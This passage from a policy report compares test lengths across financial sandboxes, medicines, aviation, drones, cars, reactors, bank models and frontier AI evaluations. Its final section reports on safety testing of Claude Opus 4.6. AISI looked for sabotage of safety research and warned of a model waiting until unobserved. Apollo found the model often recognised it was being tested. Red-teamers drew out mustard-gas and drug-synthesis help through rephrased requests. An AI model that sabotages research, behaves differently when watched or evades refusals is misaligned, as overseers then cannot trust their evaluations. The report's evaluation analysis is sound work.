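Other governments set different test periods. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as passed in 2024, lets a company test an AI product for 12 months under an agreement that relaxes some legal requirements or penalties, with one possible extension of 12 months. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 allows 36 months, or longer for good cause, and requires quarterly reports. The Monetary Authority of Singapore agrees on the length of an ordinary financial sandbox case by case. It also offers a faster, nine-month version, Sandbox Express, for activities whose risks it considers low and well understood.

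Texas thus allows a company 36 months, six times as long as the FCA normally does. A company may serve very few people in that time, so the longer period doesn't necessarily mean that Texas requires stronger evidence. None of the three sandboxes ties its test period to a failure rate or a number of uses.

### What the time limits are for

Sandbox tests have time limits largely because participants receive legal relief. The FCA can waive some of its rules for a test, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. In Texas, the attorney general cannot sue a participant for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. An end date limits how long a firm has an advantage over competitors that follow the ordinary rules, and how long its customers might have weaker protection.

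A similar concern explains why Article 60 sets a maximum test length but no minimum. The people in a real-world test are exposed to a system that nobody has yet shown to meet the Act's requirements, so a shorter test is safer for them. The time limit protects these people rather than future users, who would be better served by a longer test because it might uncover a failure before it reaches them.

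Regulators also have limited staff. A case officer who supervises one firm indefinitely can't take on another, and under the cohort system the FCA knew from the fixed end date when its officers would be free.

Going through the FCA's sandbox can take more than a year, not counting the wait for a restricted licence, and a start-up may have to pay its staff for that whole period with little revenue. The FCA now aims to give an initial answer within two to three weeks of an application and a full decision 8 to 12 weeks later. Preparation takes about four weeks, the test about six months, and the final report up to three months more. According to the FCA's 2017 report, investors could be reluctant to work with firms that had no authorisation, and at least 40% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort received investment during or after their tests. When the FCA set up the sandbox,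 it hoped that firms would be able to bring products to market faster, among other benefits.

Regulators also use sandboxes to learn how their rules apply to new products. Under the Commission's draft, participation should focus on issues that may create legal uncertainty. A few cases may be enough to settle whether a rule on financial advice applies to a chatbot, and running thousands more conversations would not help answer that question.

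### What a sandbox of this size can detect

Suppose a payments start-up tests its app on 1,000 customers, each of whom makes ten transactions a month. In six months the test covers 60,000 transactions. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 20,000 transactions.

That bound still allows many failures if the start-up grows as it hopes to. With a million customers who use the app as often as those in the test, it would process 10 million transactions a month, and a failure rate at the bound would produce 500 failures a month. Even a rate five times lower, one in 100,000, would produce 100 a month, and an app with that rate has a 55% chance of completing the sandbox test without a failure.

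The table shows how the result changes with the length of the test, for the same 1,000 customers.

| Length of test | Where such a period applies | Transactions | 95% upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Lower end of the FCA's default range | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 6 months | FCA norm; EU limit outside sandboxes | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 45% |
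| 9 months | Singapore's Sandbox Express | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 59% |
| 12 months | EU limit with extension; Utah's first period | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 70% |
| 24 months | Utah with extension | 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 91% |
| 36 months | Texas | 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 97% |

To show a failure rate below one in a million, the start-up would need 3 million transactions. Its 1,000 customers would take 25 years to make them, while 50,000 customers would take six months. The cap on customers therefore limits the evidence as much as the length of the test does, and raising the cap is often more practical than extending the test.

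These figures are also optimistic, because one customer's transactions tend to resemble each other. Someone who pays the same landlord and electricity company every month tests roughly the same thing each time. With 60 transactions per customer and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the design effect is 6.9. The 60,000 transactions are then equivalent to about 8,700 independent ones, and the bound rises to one in 2,900. At the extreme, a failure may depend entirely on the customer, for instance if the app mishandles a certain type of bank account. The test then contains only 1,000 exposures and can only rule out problems that affect more than one customer in 333. Testing the same customers for three years wouldn't lower that bound.

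Some products produce even less evidence. A customer might ask an automated adviser for a pension recommendation only once during the test. If 200 customers each get one recommendation and none is found to be harmful, up to 1.5% of recommendations could still be harmful. A six-month test would also miss many harmful recommendations, because the harm may not show until the customer retires twenty years later.

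At 20,000 supervised tasks a day, the invoice-paying agent would complete about 3.6 million in the same six months, enough to lower the bound to one in 1.2 million. That bound is 60 times lower than the payments start-up's.

Paying invoices is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, but suppose a provider tested a high-risk system with the same numbers outside a sandbox. The 150-day failure-free test would fit within the first six months, while the 315-day version, which allows two failures, would need the extension. A test for a rate of one in 10 million would take 1,500 days at this pace, which is longer than the law allows. After a full year, the best bound the provider could establish would be about one in 2.4 million. The time limit is meant to protect the people in the test, but it also restricts what the provider can prove, unless the provider can supervise more uses per day or persuade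 an authority to waive the limit in a sandbox.

### Why a short sandbox can still be worthwhile

Sandboxes are meant to test whether a product complies with the law, whether customers want it, and whether it leaves them better off, so their defenders can fairly object to judging them by how well they detect rare failures. The FCA reports that many firms used their tests to assess consumer uptake and commercial viability. Around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business models significantly before a wider launch, and one ended its test early because too few customers signed up.

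A thousand customers and six months are enough for such purposes. If a firm asks 1,000 customers whether they understood the fees, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and a problem that affects one customer in 100 is almost certain to appear. Two firms in FCA tests learned that their products worked without needing millions of transactions. In one test, customers of a large firm who used a savings tool saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. In the other, a firm used a digital currency to convert pounds to rand and send the money to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour and cost 5% to 50% less than the best alternative.

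The FCA also tries to limit the harm from rare failures during the test, whether or not the test is long enough to reveal them. It required many of the firms that moved money through digital currencies to guarantee full refunds if funds went missing. For automated financial advice, it usually had qualified advisers check the algorithm's recommendations. One firm sent customers their reports immediately but told them not to act until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

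Such checks can also improve the evidence, since an adviser who reads every report will catch mistakes that a customer would never notice. But the firm has to count each correction as a failure of the algorithm. If it counts only the harm that reached customers, it will have measured the algorithm and the adviser together, which is of little use for predicting how the product will perform once it runs without the adviser.

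EU law supports the defence too. A provider leaving a sandbox still has to go through the ordinary assessment, because leaving is not an approval. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor how their systems perform after release, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027.

The defence is weaker once other people treat a completed test as evidence of safety. Around 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first FCA cohort were moving towards a wider launch. Once the FCA removes a firm's restrictions, the firm may go from 1,000 customers to as many as it can attract. Investors told firms that the FCA's oversight gave them some reassurance. That may be justified for the firm's legal position and its customers' interest in the product, but a clean six-month record provides very little evidence about failures that occur once in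 100,000 transactions.

Better reporting would help without requiring longer tests. Under the Commission's draft, an exit report lists the activities the provider completed, the legal requirements the authority examined, and any serious incidents. The draft does not require the report to include the number of uses. A report of no serious incidents could therefore cover 200 uses or 2 million, which correspond to upper bounds on the serious-incident rate of 1.5% and about one in 670,000.

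## Test lengths set by exposure: medicines, aircraft, cars, reactors and bank models

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and banks set test lengths by counting exposures, such as patients treated, hours flown or miles driven by robotaxis. The rule of three then gives the upper limit that a test with no failures would put on the failure rate, which can be compared with the failure rate that matters. The two rates are close for reactors and banks, but so far apart for cars and airliners that regulators have to rely mainly on other evidence.

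### Medicines for long-term use

The European Medicines Agency's exposure guideline is an international standard, ICH E1, agreed by the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. It sets three figures, each for a different purpose: about 1,500 patients in all, 300 to 600 treated for six months, and 100 treated for a year.

The full group is large enough to reveal reactions that are early and fairly common. Companies should be able to describe well any reaction that affects about 1% of patients within three months, and about 15 of 1,500 patients treated for that long would have such a reaction. If a reaction never appears among 1,500 patients, the upper bound on its rate is one in 500.

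The six-month group should show whether common reactions become more or less frequent over time, and should catch delayed reactions that affect 0.5% to 5% of patients. These group sizes suit that purpose because the upper bound on a reaction's rate is 1% after 300 patients without a case and 0.5% after 600.

The figure of 100 patients for a year has a weaker basis. The drafters had little information about how reactions depend on the length of treatment, and they acknowledged that any number would be largely a judgement based on the chance of detection and practical considerations.

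A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 1,500 patients, but the chance falls to 14% for a reaction that affects one in 10,000. A single case seldom proves that the drug caused the reaction, because people also fall ill for unrelated reasons. A placebo group allows a direct comparison with this background rate of illness, which is why the guideline treats uncontrolled studies as weaker evidence of cause.

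Companies need more patients, or longer treatment, if animal studies or data on chemically related drugs suggest that harm may develop late. They also need more patients if a similar drug has caused a specific serious reaction whose frequency they must measure. They may need fewer if the disease is rare. When the guideline appeared, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required surveillance after a drug went on sale. If a reaction never appears in 500 patients, the upper bound on its rate is one in 167.

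### The rotavirus vaccines

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Intussusception can kill an infant without prompt treatment. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

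The trials before release had included five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others. The investigators could not tell from these numbers that the vaccine caused the failure, because even if it had made no difference, at least five of the six cases would have fallen in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

The makers of the next two vaccines therefore ran much larger trials. Ruiz-Palacios and colleagues (2006) tested Rotarix on 63,225 infants, and Vesikari and colleagues (2006) tested RotaTeq on 68,038. About half the infants in each trial received a placebo. Within 42 days of any dose, six infants who received RotaTeq and five who received the placebo developed intussusception.

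Those totals alone would not rule out a risk like RotaShield's, which would have added only three or four cases among 34,000 vaccinated infants. The timing of the cases was more informative, because RotaShield's cases had clustered in the two weeks after the first dose, whereas no infant who received RotaTeq had a confirmed case within 42 days of the first dose. By the rule of three, 34,000 first doses without a case give an upper bound on the risk of one in about 11,300. This is slightly below RotaShield's rate, which a trial half the size could not have excluded.

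The investigators could choose a suitable trial size because they already knew from RotaShield which failure to look for, roughly how often it occurred, and when. The trials were still too small to detect lower risks. Monitoring after release has since linked both newer vaccines to roughly one extra case of intussusception per 20,000 to 100,000 infants, a risk that health authorities consider much smaller than the benefit.

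### Aircraft: 150 or 300 hours

In the United States, a new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get one, the maker of most kinds of aircraft must carry out function and reliability flights covering the conditions of normal use. The regulation, 14 CFR 21.35, as quoted in a training sheet by the repair-station association ARSA (2025), requires at least 300 hours of these flights if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums.

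The flights must give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and function properly. If a particular failure doesn't occur in 300 hours, the upper bound on its rate is one in 100 hours. If it doesn't occur in 150 hours, the upper bound is one in 50 hours.

The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011) explains that the test flights are designed to uncover flaws that would otherwise appear very early in an airplane's life. The agency was extending the requirement to turbine airplanes weighing 6,000 pounds or less, which had been exempt because of the state of technology in 1950.

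One such airplane was the Eclipse EA-500, a very light jet. Its maker voluntarily flew 200 hours of reliability tests, half of them after certification. Between July 2007 and May 2008 the FAA received 85 reports of service difficulties, most of them about reliability. Within about a year, the agency also issued six airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct unsafe conditions.

The FAA estimated that a full test programme would have had a 70% to 75% chance of revealing one of these problems, in the sensors that measure airspeed and airflow angle. If the fault occurred at a constant rate, that chance implies about one occurrence every 110 to 140 flight hours. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would have less than a 2% chance of showing up in 150 hours.

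The aircraft maker Cessna objected that 150 hours would probably reveal nothing new about a simple, well-developed airplane with a well-developed engine. It suggested basing the requirement on the number of complex systems on board. The FAA agreed that complexity might be a suitable criterion but expected it would be hard to get everyone to agree on what counts as complex. It kept the fixed hours, so the test length depends on whether the engine is new but hardly on the rest of the design.

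### Where one in a billion comes from

Airliners must meet far stricter safety targets than any flight test could verify. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should occur on average no more than about once per billion flight hours. For failures that would injure or kill a small number of people, the limit is once per 10 million flight hours.

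The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the strictest target from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours caused by all of an aircraft's systems combined. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

To show a failure rate of one in a billion hours through flight testing, a maker would need 3 billion failure-free hours, 10 million times the 300 in the regulation. The FAA estimated a cost of $317,000 for 165 hours in small turbine airplanes. At that price, 3 billion hours would cost nearly $6 trillion, and airliners cost much more to fly.

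Makers instead use safety analysis, breaking a catastrophe down into smaller failures whose rates they can measure. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two flight computers fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. The maker can establish the rate for one computer with 300,000 failure-free hours of bench tests or service on other aircraft.

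This calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that the case for multiple program versions failed on the same assumption. A lightning strike or a shared design error could disable both computers at once. The FAA therefore tells applicants to look for common causes and, with very narrow exceptions, doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. One accepted way to limit this risk is to keep the backup's failure rate, multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden, at or below one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

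Software is harder to analyse this way because its failures come from design errors rather than wear. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine every state the system could enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants may instead use development assurance, a planned series of checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The checks are more rigorous where a failure could have more severe consequences. They reduce errors but don't yield a failure rate, so nobody has directly measured whether software meets the target of one in a billion.

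### Testing small drones as whole systems

The FAA has taken nearly the opposite approach for low-risk drones. Its durability and reliability testing relies on flying the whole aircraft, with little analysis of its parts. The European regulator suggested that the FAA's 2022 criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US, a delivery drone, require a structured development process for critical software. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that successful flight tests would provide enough confidence, given the aircraft's low risk.

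ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) describes how to plan the tests. The maker needs at least three aircraft and must keep their hardware and software unchanged throughout. The aircraft fly realistic missions at the limits of weight, wind, temperature and range. In separate flights, testers deliberately cause failures, such as disabling a motor or cutting the radio link or satellite navigation. These flights let testers see how the drone responds to a rare event without waiting for one, but they don't measure how often it will happen.

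The FAA originally planned to set the number of test hours by the population density below the drone. It dropped this plan because density can be misleading. A route through a city may follow an empty greenway, and an industrial area with few residents may be crowded during working hours. According to the Federal Register, the hours now depend on the operating environment the maker describes, so a drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The published criteria give no figures. The FAA agrees the method of compliance with each applicant, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what failure rate a certificate implies. For example, 1,000 failure-free hours would put an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 333 hours. Three drones flying eight hours a day would need six weeks to complete them.

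A drone passes the test only if no failure leads to loss of flight, loss of control, departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery zone. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that one failure not automatically restart the count if the maker could identify the cause and prove that it had fixed the problem. The FAA did not add this exception, answering that the maker must accumulate the hours successfully and that it did not intend to make analysis part of the process.

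Flying hours were a small part of the wait for drone certification. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) followed several drone makers through the process, which was initially estimated to take 90 days. After two and a half years, the researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached the flight-test stage, about halfway through. The FAA had changed the basis for setting the required hours while the companies were applying, and some document reviews took more than three months.

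Durability and reliability testing still appears to be in force, though perhaps not for long. The FAA published criteria for another delivery drone, Wing's 15-pound Hummingbird, in the Federal Register (2024). In 2025 it proposed a new rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, makers would declare that their drones meet industry standards and would not need a type certificate. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

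### Cars: 275 million miles or 50,000

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more often, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

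Less severe failures take less testing to bound because they are more common. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so the same fleet would need 3.9 million failure-free miles, or about two months. For reported crashes, which occurred 190 times per 100 million miles, it would need 1.6 million failure-free miles, or about a month.

Showing that automated cars are better than human drivers is harder. If they were truly 20% less deadly, a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, and the fleet would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the matter before release. (Other researchers have reanalysed the problem with Bayesian methods, which can also count earlier evidence.)

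California's rules of April 2026 require far less driving. The California DMV set 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles, which RAND's fleet would drive in 20 hours, and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV gave no statistical reason for these distances in its announcement.

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 17,000 miles. That is more than 30 times the rate of reported crashes with human drivers and about 5,500 times the rate of deaths. A car that crashes ten times as often as a human driver would have a 39% chance of completing a 50,000-mile phase without a crash. Across the safety-driver and driverless phases, a light vehicle must drive at least 100,000 miles in total, which gives a bound of one failure in 33,000 miles if the system stays the same. A heavy vehicle must drive a million miles, which gives a bound of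 one in 334,000 miles.

A company can also meet the requirement even if its vehicles crash during the test miles. A safety driver can prevent a crash that the system would have caused, so the company has to study interventions as well as collisions. Manufacturers now also report events that are more common than crashes, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles getting stuck. They can learn a good deal about these events from thousands of miles of driving, but it's uncertain how well the events predict deaths.

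The mileage is therefore a minimum, and the main argument for safety has to come from elsewhere. California requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. According to the law firm Covington, it must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if needed. Federal regulators had only encouraged companies to publish assessments, and did not approve or comment on them.

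A safety case can draw on simulation, engineering analysis and driving elsewhere, none of which would count towards a simple limit on crashes per test mile. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. The DMV must find that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before it permits commercial deployment, but the rules don't define that term, so two careful officials could disagree about the same evidence.

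Miles already driven are less useful for predicting future failures once the system or its operational profile changes. For example, a car that has driven only on weekdays has no record in Saturday-night traffic. According to Covington, after certain changes of this kind, the manufacturer needs a revised safety case as well as the additional mileage. For heavy vehicles, at least 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California, which limits how much a company can rely on miles from roads that may be quite different.

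### Reactor protection software

A reactor's protection system monitors sensors and shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Because the system is rarely needed, engineers express its reliability as the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an event that requires it to act, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump.

To show with 99% confidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. If real demands occurred once a year, a single reactor would take 4,600 years to supply them. But engineers can feed the system simulated sensor readings from accidents. At ten minutes per simulated accident, the test would take 32 days. Butler and Finelli treated slow systems of this kind as an exception. The results are also easy to check, because engineers usually only need to know whether the system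 shut the reactor down in time.

Choosing the accidents is the difficult part, because they have to match the operational profile of a real reactor and there are few real accidents to compare them with.

If the program fails during the test, engineers must repair the fault, and a common proposal is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the test from zero. *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) showed that this is not always as cautious as it seems. Restarting discards the earlier successes, but it also discards the evidence that the developers left a fault in the program. The repair may not work, or the program may contain similar faults. The drone makers who wanted credit for a repair had the opposite concern, that they would lose all their previous hours because of one fault.

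One failure per 1,000 demands is a much looser target than the one in a billion for airliners, and it is enough only because other things must also go wrong before an accident happens. With one demand a year, such a system would fail to stop a developing accident about once in 1,000 years. Adding a second, independent system of the same quality would reduce that to once in a million years. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a computer-based protection system and a second one that doesn't use software, so the two can't share a programming error.

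British nuclear regulators also want evidence that the developers built the software to a high standard, and independent checks, including statistical testing. European regulators have advised extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing for that rate at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulated accidents, or nearly eleven months at ten minutes each.

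### Bank risk models

Large banks use models to forecast how much they could lose on their trading in a day. The standard test, which the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced in 1996, uses the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors compare forecasts with results over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and record an exception each time the actual loss is larger.

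A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average, so the test allows some failures. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone, where supervisors presume the model is flawed. The committee chose three zones because any single cut-off would either reject many correct models or accept many flawed ones.

The test is poor at telling correct models from faulty ones. A correct model has an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. A model that underestimates risk enough to produce exceptions twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone and only a 3% chance of reaching the red zone. Even a model that produces exceptions three times as often as it should has a 13% chance of a green result.

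Even a year without exceptions would not show that the model's exception rate is within the claimed 1%, because the upper bound on the rate would be 1.2%.

Supervisors could judge models more accurately over 1,000 days. If they rejected models with 16 or more exceptions, they would reject about 5% of correct models and accept about 15% of those with twice the proper exception rate. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the bank will have changed its model and its investments. Nobody can speed up the test, because each trading day produces only one result. Exceptions also tend to cluster during crises, so 250 calm days provide less evidence than 250 independent days would.

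Supervisors can require a period of live testing before a bank uses its model to calculate capital, the money it must hold against losses. The 250-day test then continues for as long as the model is in use, and its result affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the 2019 version of the committee's standard, the bank multiplies the model's risk estimate by 1.5 in the green zone and by up to 2 in the red zone. The multiplier leaves a margin for errors that the test misses. Supervisors also review how the bank built the model and how it performs under imagined crises.

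### The gap between the test and the target

The required tests come closest to demonstrating the failure rate that matters when engineers can easily simulate exposures, as with reactors, or when the regulator tolerates fairly frequent failures, as with bank models. In the table, the gap is the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, divided by the rate that matters. The bounds are at 95% confidence, except for reactors, which are at 99%.

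| Sector | Exposure | Upper bound if no failure occurs | Rate that matters | Gap | Main other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 1,500 patients | 1 in 500 patients | 1 in 10,000, the extra risk from RotaShield | 20 | Control groups, animal studies, related drugs, monitoring after release |
| Aircraft | 300 flight hours with a new type of turbine engine | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 1 billion hours, for each catastrophic failure condition | 10 million | Safety analysis, backup systems, development assurance |
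| Cars | 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles in California | 1 in 17,000 miles | 1 in 92 million miles, the human death rate | 5,500 | Safety case, reports of less serious events |
| Reactors | 4,600 simulated demands | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1,000 demands | None | Review of the software's development, a second protection system |
| Bank models | 250 trading days | 1 in 83 days | 1 in 100 days | 1.2 | Extra capital, review of the model, crisis scenarios |

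## How long frontier AI models are tested now, and proposed minimum periods

Outside evaluators usually get between a few days and three weeks to test a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before its release. Except for China's, the official rules and proposals for longer tests also specify the length in days rather than exposures.

### Documented test windows

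*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model compiled most of the list, and a person spot-checked it. The list may not be typical of the industry because it omits the many models with no published testing period.

Most of the table's rows come from that list. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, and the last row comes from METR (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for deception and other signs that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

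| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | From first access to the end of the evaluation |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | The evaluation; access began 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | The evaluation |
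| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing of an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First access came 12 days before release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two pre-release versions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR's observations date from 47 days before release |

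Published testing periods measure different things. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had access four weeks before release but evaluated the model for three weeks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's report gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR's report gives three weeks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour).

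Preparation explains part of the difference between access and testing. Evaluators have to connect the model to their software, fix tasks that don't work and often write new ones. If this takes *s* days, the length of a test becomes

*s* + *n*/*r* + *L* days,

where *n* is again the number of exposures, *r* the number per day and *L* the time for which someone must follow each one. A short window leaves *s* much the same and takes the time away from the runs. An evaluator who needs five days to prepare has three days left in an eight-day window and 16 in a three-week window. The longer window is less than three times as long but yields more than five times as many runs.

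Evaluators also often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which the developer may later change. A test that finds no failures in a checkpoint gives an upper bound on the released model's failure rate only if the changes did not make the failure more likely. AISI mainly tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model too.

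Little has been published about how long the latest models were tested. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September 2026, 47 days before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is dated 9 November. METR therefore reached its view well before release, but the dates don't show how long it spent testing. It worked with an early version of the model and information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

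A short test can sometimes show what a model is able to do. If a model completes a task half the time, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one success. It takes far more runs to show that a model will almost never do something harmful that it is able to do.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could show

AISI spent its three working days on one of these harder questions. It put Claude Opus 4.6 in simulated situations inside an AI company, looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and found none. The system card's summary doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such attempts. The bound would be about one in 330 with 1,000 independent runs, and about one in 3,300 with 10,000.

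AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or might wait until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. A longer test of the same kind would help detect rare sabotage, but not sabotage by a model that waits until it expects not to be caught.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Anthropic's model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo's preliminary tests showed no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

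Apollo needed a longer *s* to build tests that the model would not recognise so easily. Repeating its existing tests thousands of times would have produced more results of the same doubtful value, so its difficulty had little to do with the rule of three.

Anthropic's own tests were much larger. In its automated audit, one AI model follows a short written instruction to set up situations and play the user, and an AI model then scores the conversations. The audit made about 100,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.6, in about 2,400 investigations based on some 750 instructions. If a failure never appeared and all the queries were independent, the upper bound on its rate would be one in 33,000 queries. But if the result depended entirely on the instruction, the audit would contain only 750 independent exposures, and the bound would be one in 250 instructions.

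Anthropic states that an audit of this size is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures", because it is far smaller than a full deployment. Anthropic also reports mainly average scores, which can hide rare but severe behaviour. It notes that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to spoil a friend's birthday party.

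Some failures appeared only when the testers changed the situation. In a small pilot, they let the model operate a desktop computer with ordinary office programs, and in one case it wrote instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Such misuse was absent or much rarer in the text-only tests. In another exercise, an AI system ran about fifty rounds of twenty auditors each, studying their findings and choosing new directions between rounds. It found that the model reliably refused direct requests for help in making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas. Because the auditors seek out weak spots, their findings can't be used to estimate how often users will meet such failures.

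The schedule affected the quality of the tests as well as their size. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment, but thought the risk was small for this model.

### Official standards in the EU, the United States and China

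The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. As quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are, roughly, those large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure on the grounds that evaluators often need this long to complete the stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new.

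None of the evaluations in the table with a stated duration took 20 business days. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, with four weeks of access but only three weeks of work. Testers had longer access to some earlier models. Red-teamers could use versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, though nobody has published how much of that time each of them spent testing.

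AEF-1 justifies its 20 business days by the time evaluators need for their work. This is sensible, since Apollo ran short of that kind of time, but the justification doesn't include a failure rate that the test should rule out. Two evaluators who test for all 20 days would both meet the standard, even if one completes 200 independent runs a day and can reach an upper bound of one in 1,300 on the failure rate, while the other completes 20,000 a day and can reach one in 133,000.

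In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The 30 days are a maximum, like the EU's six-month limit on real-world tests, so a developer that grants only one week of access is also within the limit.

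According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, EO 14409 sets up a classified assessment of what models can do in cyberattacks and defence. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a given type of network, because a single success would show that it can. Since the assessment is classified, outsiders can't check what the government counts as a result or how many attempts it makes.

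China sets a minimum number of test questions instead of a minimum testing period. Its basic security requirements for generative AI services appeared in 2024 as technical document TC260-003 and became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the following year. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as discrimination or content the state prohibits. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also draw at least 300 from a separate set of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%.

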